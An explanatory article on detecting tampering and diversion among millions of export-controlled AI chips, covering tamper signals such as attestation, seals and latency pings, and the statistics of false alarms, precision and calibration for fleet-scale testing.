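# Testing millions of governed AI chips for tampering: false alarms and false discovery control

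## Governed chips, tamper signals and what counts as a false alarm

A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a processor built to train or run AI models) whose location, integrity or use is subject to verification under a law, licence or agreement. The verifier may be an export control agency, a treaty inspectorate or an auditor working for either. Its job is to find the few chips that have been moved, opened or altered without permission among a very large number that have not.

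Tamper tests sometimes raise an alarm on a chip that is in perfect order. When millions of chips are tested every day, even a very low error rate produces many false alarms, and the verifier has to decide how many of the alarms to believe. False discovery control is a family of statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms among all alarms raised. The methods were developed for other fields, and no known published study applies them to governed chips. Using them here therefore requires combining established statistics, field data on ordinary chip faults and invented examples.

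### Why verifiers rely on detection

The clearest current example of governed chips comes from US export law. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. They also need one to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. International agreements on AI could later increase the number of governed chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that verification can also help chip owners,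 since accurate location reports would let them show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

A tamper-proof chip would make most of this testing unnecessary, but nobody yet has one that would hold against a determined state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. They judged that both security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them will probably remain circumventable until research advances a good deal. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured.

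A verifier who cannot prevent tampering can still try to detect it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. They state that their proposed checks detect violations and that an investigation has to follow.

Politics also favors schemes without automatic shutdown. The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would not require chipmakers to build in a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip from working outside an approved area), according to the bill text quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that tracking a chip by the delay of its replies requires neither a kill switch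 nor a backdoor. Under such a scheme, a suspicious chip keeps running, and a person has to decide how seriously to take the suspicion.

### Four kinds of tamper signal

A tamper signal is any measurement that may indicate tampering. Four kinds matter for a large fleet, and each has innocent causes.

**Attestation** is a cryptographic check of a chip's identity and integrity. NVIDIA described its version in May 2026, in a technical post on Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data center chips. A small program on the host computer collects measurements from the chip, signed with the chip's own certificate, and sends them to an NVIDIA server. The server compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. To pass, a chip needs a configuration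 that is both known to be good and up to date, so a chip whose owner has put off a firmware update could plausibly fail.

**Tamper sensors and seals** show that somebody has opened an enclosure. A seal breaks visibly, while a sensor, such as a switch under the lid, records the opening electronically. Repair is the obvious innocent cause, since a technician who replaces a dead fan breaks the seal just as an intruder would.

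**Location pings** measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The delay gives a maximum distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the query came from at most 1,000 kilometres away (5 milliseconds each way). The precision is modest, about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

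The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* identifies network congestion, which lengthens the delay, as a source of false positives. Because congestion can only add time, a quick authentic reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply is rather weak evidence that the chip is far away.

A chip that doesn't reply is harder to interpret. It may be switched off, in storage or diverted to a forbidden buyer, and the verifier's log looks the same in all three cases. Avellar and Grunewald warn that delay-based checks give little visibility while chips are being shipped or warehoused before installation. Some data centers also run offline on purpose, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents on-site audits as the alternative for them.

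**Inspection results** come from people who visit a site, read serial numbers and compare them with a record of what should be there. That record is often inadequate. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up everything shipped to a customer over time and contain no current inventory. If an owner received 1,000 chips and lawfully retired 40 of them after they failed, an inspector using the export filings would find the site 40 chips short. Avellar and Grunewald note that owners with Data Center Validated End User authorisation did have to keep inventory logs, but the November rule removed that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight.

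The four kinds of signal differ a lot in cost, which affects how a verifier can combine them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, recommends a central ping system to produce leads and physical inspections to follow them up. CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, which would prevent some innocent mismatches. However, CSET is lukewarm about the whole approach and says the shortcomings of location verification have had too little attention.

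### What exists in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. By 11 November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve its inclusion in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg report of 4 December that relies on unnamed people close to the talks. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment looked likely.

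The act, as Eastland describes it, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Pings are only one way to comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as the others. (A company attestation is a firm's own statement and has nothing to do with the cryptographic check.)

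*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which may differ from the final text. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which could mean the end of 2027. The quoted passage sets a standard of "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", but gives no figure for tolerable errors.

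Fleet Intelligence comes closest to a working system. It was opt-in when NVIDIA first presented it in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described this as limiting its use against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The company said the software currently covers over 100,000 data center chips and that it will keep checking customer sites in person.

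The service infers location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its integrity check, attestation, works only on NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so owners of the older Hopper chips get only the monitoring.

NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor its technical post contains a false alarm rate, and no published rates for any tamper-alarm regime in the field have come to light. In small-scale laboratory tests, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* recognised individual chips by small physical differences in the hardware with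 up to 100% accuracy. But a small test without errors cannot rule out an error rate that would be troublesome across millions of chips.

*Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, predicts that legitimate firms would spend time and money reporting false positives while smuggling continued. Supporters of location tracking answer that the technology is ready. Without error rates from a working fleet, neither side can say how large the burden on legitimate firms would be.

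### The four statistical terms

A test begins with a **null hypothesis**, which for a single chip is the assumption that nobody has tampered with it. Tampering here must include the unauthorised removal of an intact chip as well as interference with its hardware, firmware or reports. Otherwise, a smuggled chip that still works properly would count as untampered.

The **p-value** is the probability that an untampered chip gives a signal at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a verifier has a million past ping replies from untampered chips at one approved site, and 200 of them took 40 milliseconds or longer. Today a chip registered there replies after 40 milliseconds. Its p-value is

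p = P(delay ≥ 40 ms, if untampered) ≈ 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002.

The calculation assumes that the chip has not been tampered with and leaves out how common tampering is, so the result does not mean there is a 0.02% chance that the chip is untampered.

Next the verifier chooses a threshold. If it raises an alarm at every delay of 40 milliseconds or more, its **false alarm rate**, written α, is 0.0002: the probability that one test on one untampered chip raises an alarm. The **detection probability** is the probability that a test on a tampered chip raises an alarm, which in this example means the share of replies from diverted chips that take at least 40 milliseconds. Lowering the threshold to 30 milliseconds would catch more diverted chips and also more chips on a congested network. Each test has one of four outcomes:

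| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Untampered chip** (null hypothesis true) | False alarm, probability α | Correct all-clear, probability 1 − α |
| **Tampered chip** (null hypothesis false) | Detection, probability equal to the detection probability | Missed tampering, probability 1 − detection probability |

The false alarm probability α is easier to estimate than the detection probability, because untampered chips are plentiful and a verifier can observe them for months. Confirmed cases of tampering are scarce, and the detection probability depends on what the tamperer does, so any estimate of it holds only for a particular scenario.

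Pass-or-fail signals fit the same scheme. Suppose that on a given day 1 untampered chip in 2,000 fails attestation because of old firmware. Then every chip that fails has a p-value of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, and every chip that passes has a p-value of 1. The cryptography may make it practically certain that a failing chip's measurements differ from the reference values, but this doesn't lower the p-value, because old firmware can cause the difference as well as tampering.

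In the statistical sense, an alarm is false whenever the null hypothesis that nobody tampered with the chip is true, even if the detector worked correctly. The broken seal on the repaired server and the missing reply from the chip in the warehouse are therefore both false alarms. A verifier may still care about late firmware updates or undeclared repairs, which could breach a licence condition, but it should count them separately from tampering.

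### From chip to country

A null hypothesis can also cover a group of chips, for example that nobody has tampered with any chip in a given rack. The relevant levels are the chip, the server (one machine holding several chips), the rack (a cabinet of servers), the site, the operator that runs one or more sites, and the country.

Some tamper signals apply to a single chip, and others to a whole server or site. Attestation gives a result for each chip, while a seal on a server's lid covers every chip inside. A ping that locates a chip to within 20 miles cannot distinguish between two data centers in the same city. An inspection may show only that a site has fewer chips than it should, without identifying which are missing.

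Faults can also occur at different levels. In its documentation for cloud partners, NVIDIA uses the term "failure domain" for a set of resources that can fail together because they share something, such as a host, rack, power source, network switch or whole facility. For example, one broken switch can stop signals from every chip that connects through it.

Penalties tend to fall on operators and sometimes on whole countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia. He supports safeguards against smuggling but worries that the new licence rules could be "vilifying an entire region", because customers who have already passed screening now face another layer of checks.

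The number of null hypotheses a verifier tests depends on whether they are about chips, racks or sites. A hypothetical fleet might have 10 million governed chips at 100 sites of 100,000 each, in racks of 72. If the verifier tests each chip once a day, it has 10 million null hypotheses a day at the chip level, about 139,000 at the rack level and 100 at the site level.

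## How many false alarms a data center or a national fleet produces

From here on, the example is the hypothetical fleet of 10 million governed chips at 100 sites, with each chip tested once a day. Real fleets are close enough to that size for the alarm counts to be informative.

### The size of the example fleet

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research institute Epoch AI. About half were NVIDIA's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. If the number of chips divides in roughly the same way, the United States had about 14 million at the end of 2025, and all countries other than the United States and China had fewer than 4 million combined.

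Both figures have grown since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fleet of 10 million could therefore represent most of the American chips under a future treaty, or the exported chips that US law might cover in a few years.

An NVIDIA spokesperson suggested a larger total in October 2026, referring to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That is hard to reconcile with about 10 million NVIDIA chips at the end of 2025, unless sales in 2026 were extremely strong or the spokesperson included GPUs that Epoch AI doesn't count as AI chips.

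The independent estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anybody has switched them on, and does not subtract retired ones. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the institute cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to about 1.4 million. Errors of this size matter little here because the number of false alarms is proportional to the size of the fleet. Doubling the fleet only doubles the alarms, whereas plausible values of the false alarm rate α differ by factors of thousands.

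Sites of 100,000 chips also exist. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs of that size at Meta. A cluster this large doesn't fit into one data center building, so a "site" here means a group of neighboring buildings. Sites may get much bigger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 2 million chips by June 2030 if past trends continue.

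### Counting the alarms

If a verifier tests m untampered chips, and each test has a false alarm rate of α, then on average

expected false alarms = m × α.

The chance of getting at least one false alarm takes one more step. Each chip stays quiet with probability 1 − α. If the chips behave independently, all m of them stay quiet with probability (1 − α)^m, and so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

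The table applies both formulas to one site and to the whole fleet, treating every chip as untampered.

| α per chip per day | False alarms per site per day | Chance of at least one at a site in a day | False alarms nationally per day | Chance of at least one nationally in a day | False alarms nationally per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 100 | over 99.99% | 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3,650,000 |
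| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | over 99.99% | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 365,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 63% | 100 | over 99.99% | 36,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 | over 99.99% | 3,650 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% | 365 |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000027 | 0.003% | 0.0027 | 0.27% | 1 |

Many scientific fields accept a false alarm rate of 1 in 20 for a single experiment. Across the national fleet, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms a day. At a rate of 1 in a million, the national verifier would still receive ten a day, although staff at a single site would see only about one every ten days.

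The last row shows the α needed to average one false alarm a year across the whole country. The verifier runs 3.65 billion tests a year, so α has to be 1 in 3.65 billion. If the chips are independent, about 37% of years would have no false alarm and about 26% would have two or more.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. A verifier that pings every chip hourly instead of daily runs 24 times as many tests, so at the same α per test it should expect 24 times as many false alarms. Internet companies face a similar problem because they continuously monitor millions of measurements of their own services. In *Practical data monitoring in the internet-services domain*, Galagali (2022) writes that accuracy has improved but that these companies still have to investigate many false alarms, which he attributes to the number of measurements.

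In practice, chips will not all have the same α, so the expected count is the sum of the individual rates, and a small group can dominate it. If 1% of the fleet is an older model with a false alarm rate 100 times that of the rest, those 100,000 chips would produce about as many false alarms as the other 9.9 million together.

### Why the average does not depend on independence

The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm assumes that chips raise false alarms independently, but the formula for the expected number does not. If each untampered chip scores 1 on a day when it raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise, its average score is α. The number of false alarms that day is the sum of the scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the scores depend on one another.

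The day-to-day spread depends on whether false alarms on different chips are correlated. Take two sites of 100,000 chips, both with an α of 10⁻⁴. At the first site the chips are independent, so the verifier sees about 10 false alarms a day, and between 4 and 16 on roughly 96% of days. At the second site the only cause of false alarms is a fault that strikes every chip at once, on one day in 10,000, so the verifier sees 100,000 alarms in a single day about once every 27 years and none on other days. Both sites average 10 false alarms a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is over 99.99% at the first and 0.01% at the second.

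*Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) makes this point for genetics, where researchers test very large numbers of hypotheses on few samples. The expected number of false discoveries is easy to calculate, but dependence between the tests greatly affects its variance, so a formula that assumes independence is inadequate. Chips in a real fleet share power, cooling and firmware, so real fleets presumably lie somewhere between the two imaginary sites.

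### How many of the alarms are real

A verifier needs more than the number of false alarms to judge how far to trust any one alarm. It needs the precision, which is the share of alarms that come from tampered chips.

Suppose that somebody has tampered with 100 of the 10 million chips and that the test has a detection probability of 90%. The verifier can expect 90 real alarms in a day's round of tests. At an α of 10⁻⁴, the other 9,999,900 chips produce about 1,000 false ones, and the precision is

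90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

At an α of 10⁻⁶ there are only about 10 false alarms, and the precision is 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. In general, with T tampered chips in a fleet of m and a detection probability of d,

precision ≈ T × d / (T × d + (m − T) × α).

In this example, a chip that fails a test with an α of 1 in 10,000 still has a 92% chance of being untampered, because the base rate (the share of all chips that have been tampered with) is low.

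The next table varies the number of tampered chips and keeps the detection probability at 90%.

| Tampered chips among 10 million | Precision at α = 10⁻³ | Precision at α = 10⁻⁴ | Precision at α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The same test can therefore be nearly useless or very good, depending on how many chips have been tampered with. If there are ten times as many tampered chips, the verifier can tolerate an α about ten times as high and keep the same precision.

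Nobody knows which row is right. An NVIDIA spokesperson quoted by Tom's Hardware put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", which would mean fewer than 50,000 chips in this fleet. But NVIDIA has an interest in a low figure, and court cases cover only smuggling that somebody discovered. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, and a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 of them, so the number of physical chips could be quite a bit lower.

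Both figures are for diversion without a working verification system, and such a system might deter some smugglers. Neither covers interference with firmware, sensors or seals, for which there seems to be no estimate. If a verifier is looking for mass diversion, the lower rows of the table may apply, where even a mediocre test does well.

Finding one small operation is much harder. Lava, an Israeli security firm, says it identified 32 banned B300 chips inside China Telecom's network. If the example fleet had 32 tampered chips, the precision would be about 3% at an α of 10⁻⁴ and 74% at 10⁻⁶.

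As a verifier removes tampered chips, a larger share of its alarms will be false. Suppose it finds and removes 90 of the 100 tampered chips on the first day. The next day it can expect 9 real alarms from the remaining 10 and, at an α of 10⁻⁴, another 1,000 false ones. Precision has dropped from 8% to 0.9%, although the test has not changed. An operator who complains in the second year that almost all alarms are false may well be right, but the program may still have worked because it removed most of the tampered chips earlier.

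### What false alarm rate a verifier can afford

The calculation also runs backwards. If the verifier can investigate C false alarms a year and wants to look into every alarm, the highest α it can afford is

α = C / (365 × m).

With 1,000 investigations a year, or 10 per site, the maximum α is 1,000 / 3.65 billion, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Real alarms also use up this capacity, so a verifier that expects 90 of them has 910 investigations left for false alarms, which lowers the maximum α to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. How large C can be depends on how much work an investigation takes, which might be a repeated ping or a visit by inspectors.

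If the verifier lowers α by moving the threshold of the same test, it will also detect fewer tampered chips. The precision table doesn't show this because it holds the detection probability at 90% throughout. The size of the drop depends on the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that readings from untampered chips follow a bell curve and that tampering shifts the whole curve up by five standard deviations. The detection probability is then 90% at an α of 10⁻⁴, and a stricter threshold lowers it as follows:

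| False alarms the verifier can investigate per year | Affordable α per chip per day | Detection probability of one test |
|---|---|---|
| 365,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 68% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 33% |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11% |

Cutting false alarms from 365,000 a year to 1,000 loses less than half of the detections, which is probably a worthwhile trade. With a single false alarm a year, the test would catch about one tampered chip in nine. The exact percentages assume that signals follow a bell curve, which may not hold for real signals so far from the average.

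A verifier might keep a higher α and investigate only some of the alarms. With an α of 10⁻⁶, it would receive about 3,650 false alarms a year, and with capacity for 1,000 investigations it could check roughly 27% of them. If it chose at random, a real alarm would have the same 27% chance of being investigated. Investigating the most extreme readings first would work better, but for alarms of a single kind this amounts to setting a stricter threshold after the fact.

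### A yardstick from ordinary faults

All the values of α so far are invented because none have been published. The closest real data are on how often large groups of AI chips have ordinary problems.

Meta published a detailed count in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 language model, on up to 16,384 GPUs, the company recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, which gives a rate of

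419 / (54 × 16,384) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ per chip per day.

At this rate the example fleet would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day at each site and about 4,700 nationally. If each one set off a tamper alarm, and 90 real alarms came in on the same day, about 2% of that day's alarms would be real.

These were training interruptions, not tamper alarms. A chip can crash and later pass its identity check, and a broken seal doesn't stop a training run. Many of the interruptions also had causes outside the GPUs. Meta attributes 54 to software bugs, 35 to network switches and cables, and 32 to unplanned maintenance of host computers. The GPU categories in Meta's table add up to 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%, although the accompanying text gives 58.7%. Counting only those 268 lowers the rate to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

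Newer figures from Meta are of the same order of magnitude. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Servers of that generation usually hold eight GPUs, so this is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ interruptions per chip per day. They also report one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ per chip per day. The national fleet would have 8,000 failures a day at that rate.

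The causes of interruptions changed more between the two jobs than the rate did. Faulty GPUs accounted for about a third of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, but faulty GPU computation accounted for only 7.4% in the later job, where memory faults had become the largest category. Meta also traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven host computers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. If false tamper alarms are concentrated in the same way, a verifier will have fewer machines to examine than alarms.

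The fault rate gives a rough idea of how selective a tamper test has to be. A verifier that can carry out 1,000 investigations a year needs an α no higher than 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary faults occur at a rate of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. If every such fault could produce a suspicious signal, the verifier would have to attribute all but about 1 in 1,700 of them to ordinary causes without an investigation.

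Automation can do much of this. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, and automated systems handled the rest. At that rate, the national fleet would still need about 34 such interventions a day, or more than 12,000 a year. Meta's automation also had the easier task of restarting the training job. A verifier has to establish that a fault was innocent, and the records that could show this usually belong to the operator it is checking.

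## Calibrating the test on untampered chips

To convert a raw signal into a p-value, the verifier has to know how untampered chips behave. A thousand records from such chips give a fair idea of the most extreme 5%, which is enough for an everyday threshold. But a national fleet needs thresholds near one in a million, and a thousand records contain almost no information about events that rare.

A few checks can be calibrated by mathematics alone. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes a check on a GPU's matrix multiplications. A correct product satisfies the check's equations exactly, so nobody has to collect samples of correct products. (The paper also proves that the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 2⁻¹⁴¹.) Most tamper signals have no such equations. Even for attestation, we can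 learn how often old firmware makes an untampered chip fail only from records.

### Ranking a chip against clean records

The most direct method is the **conformal p-value**. The verifier collects a calibration set, meaning n records from chips it believes to be untampered, and gives each record a score that is higher the more suspicious the signal. When a new chip reports, the verifier counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by n + 1:

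p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

With 9,999 calibration records, of which 3 score at least as high as the new chip, the p-value is 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004.

If the new chip is untampered and its record was produced in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,000. Its chance of landing in the top four is therefore 4 in 10,000, whatever the distribution of scores. The added one counts the new chip. Without it, a chip that outscored every calibration record would get a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that no untampered chip could score that high.

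The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value of 10⁻⁶ requires 999,999 clean records. The threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which limits false alarms to 1,000 a year, requires about 3.65 million. The example fleet generates 10 million records a day, but the records also have to be independent. If a million records come from 10,000 chips over 100 days, and each chip's score barely changes from day to day, the set contains little more information than 10,000 records would. Chips that share a rack and its faults cause the same problem. The formula would still return p-values as low as 10⁻⁶, but they would no longer be reliable.

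The false alarm rate also depends on which calibration records the verifier happens to collect. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rate is right only on average over many possible calibration sets, while a real user has just one. With 999,999 records and an α of 10⁻⁶, a chip raises an alarm only if it outscores every record, so the test depends entirely on the highest-scoring one. By the formula the paper uses, the true false alarm rate then has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a 5% chance of exceeding 3 × 10⁻⁶. A verifier that expected 10 false alarms a day would therefore have a 5% chance of averaging more than 30 until it recalibrated.

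The false alarm rate varies less with more calibration records. Its relative spread is about 1/√(nα), so reducing the spread to 10% at this threshold takes 100 million independent records. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected p-value that is valid at all thresholds at once for at least 90% of calibration sets. Its smallest value is about 4.6/n, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes roughly 4.6 million records.

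A verifier can manage with fewer records if there is a lot of tampering to find. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb for the number of clean records:

n ≈ m / (q × k).

Here m is the number of tests, q is the average share of alarms that the verifier will allow to be false, and k is the number of tampered chips it could detect if it knew exactly how untampered chips behave (counted as at least 1). With 10 million tests and a q of 10%, the verifier needs about 100 million clean records if one chip is detectable, but only about a million if 100 are. They applied the method to a search for faint galaxies, with about 3.3 million tests and about as many clean records. They also prove that, with far fewer clean records than tests, no method can in general limit false alarms and still detect as much as one that knows the clean distribution.

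### Fitting a curve to the tail

A verifier with too few records can fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, suggests a standard form for scores above some high level u:

P(score > u + y) ≈ P(score > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. At ξ = 0 the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

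Suppose the verifier has 10,000 clean records and sets u so that 100 of them lie above it. The verifier estimates ξ = 0 and puts its threshold 9.2σ above u, where the fitted curve gives a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁶. With only 100 records in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be 0.1. In that case the real false alarm rate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the fleet produces nearly 150 false alarms a day instead of 10. If ξ is 0.2, the fleet produces about 540 a day.

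A larger error arises when the rare signals have a cause that is missing from the sample. Imagine that once in 100,000 chip-days a network fault sends a chip's traffic through another continent and adds 80 milliseconds to its reply. A sample of 10,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A curve fitted to the ordinary replies might then give an 80-millisecond delay a probability of practically zero, yet a fleet of 10 million chips would have 100 such delays a day. No choice of curve solves this, because the sample has no information about the fault.

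Poor fits occur in practice. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, examined a detector that fitted a bell curve to measurements of real office network traffic. Setting the threshold from the fitted curve did not control the number of alerts, which indicated that the curve did not fit the traffic.

### What 1,628 clean steps can support

Published false alarm counts for chip monitoring are rare, but one exists for hardware faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector of silent data corruption, which occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. The detector repeats some calculations exactly. It also measures how much the signal grows at certain points in the network and compares each GPU with the median of the others. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on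 six GPUs.

These comparisons were calibrated on 100 clean training steps. With each threshold set at the highest score in those steps, 33 of 200 further clean steps raised an alarm on Llama and 17 of 200 on Qwen. The detector combines 16 thresholds, which helps explain the high rates. If each threshold had a 1 in 101 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 15% of clean steps would raise at least one.

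They therefore multiplied the highest clean scores by 2.5, which left no alarms in the 200 steps on either model. This is extrapolation, since 100 records cannot give a conformal p-value below 1/101. On Llama, the detector caught all 48 small injected faults with a multiplier of 1, but only 17 with a multiplier of 1.5 or 2.5.

The 200 steps could not serve as a fair test of the final detector, because they had guided the choice of multiplier. Xia and colleagues ran another 814 clean steps on each model and got one alarm in 1,628 steps, or 0.061%. The exact 95% confidence interval for such a count runs from the rate at which one or more alarms would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which one or fewer would:

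1 − (1 − α)^1628 = 0.025 gives α ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

(1 − α)^1628 + 1628 α (1 − α)^1627 = 0.025 gives α ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³.

Even the lower limit is about 16 times as high as 10⁻⁶. A tamper test with this record, run once per chip per day on the example fleet, would raise an estimated 6,100 false alarms a day, with an interval from about 160 to 34,000. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats successive steps of a training run as independent.

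Even with no alarms in 1,628 steps, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 3/1,628, or 0.18%, which is some 1,800 times higher than 10⁻⁶. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶, a verifier needs about 3 million independent tests on untampered chips with no alarms, or 4.7 million with one. TrainSDC doesn't need such a low rate, because a false alarm only makes the computer repeat one training step, which is far less work than sending an inspector.

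### Learning normal behavior from the fleet

If most of the fleet is untampered, the verifier can try to learn normal behavior from the fleet itself. The statistician Bradley Efron popularized this idea as the **empirical null**. It came out of genetics, where new devices required thousands of hypothesis tests at once (Efron, 2008, *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*). The verifier puts all scores on a common scale on which untampered chips should in theory follow a bell curve with center 0 and standard deviation 1. It then fits a bell curve to the middle of the actual distribution and uses the fitted center and width to calculate p-values.

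The theoretical curve is often wrong. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) show that it fits four well-known datasets poorly, and they warn that using it can do more harm than not correcting for the number of tests. If the true standard deviation in the example fleet were 1.2 instead of 1, a threshold meant to give 10 false alarms a day would give about 370.

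Widespread tampering distorts the empirical null because the verifier estimates it from all chips, including the tampered ones. In the next table, the scores of untampered chips follow a standard normal distribution, and tampering raises a chip's score by five standard deviations. The verifier estimates the null's center from the median of all scores and its width from their middle half, then sets a threshold for an α of 10⁻⁶.

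| Share of chips tampered with | Estimated center | Estimated width | Threshold | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (true values) | 0 | 1 | 4.8 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 4.8 | 58% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.15 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.50 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 3.63 | 18.2 | practically 0% |

Roquain and Verzelen prove that the approach can match a test that uses the true curve only if the number of non-null cases grows more slowly than n/log(n). For 10 million chips, n/log(n) is about 620,000, or 6% of the fleet. The theorem applies to very large samples and does not set an exact limit, but they also consider the method questionable once about 10% of cases are non-null.

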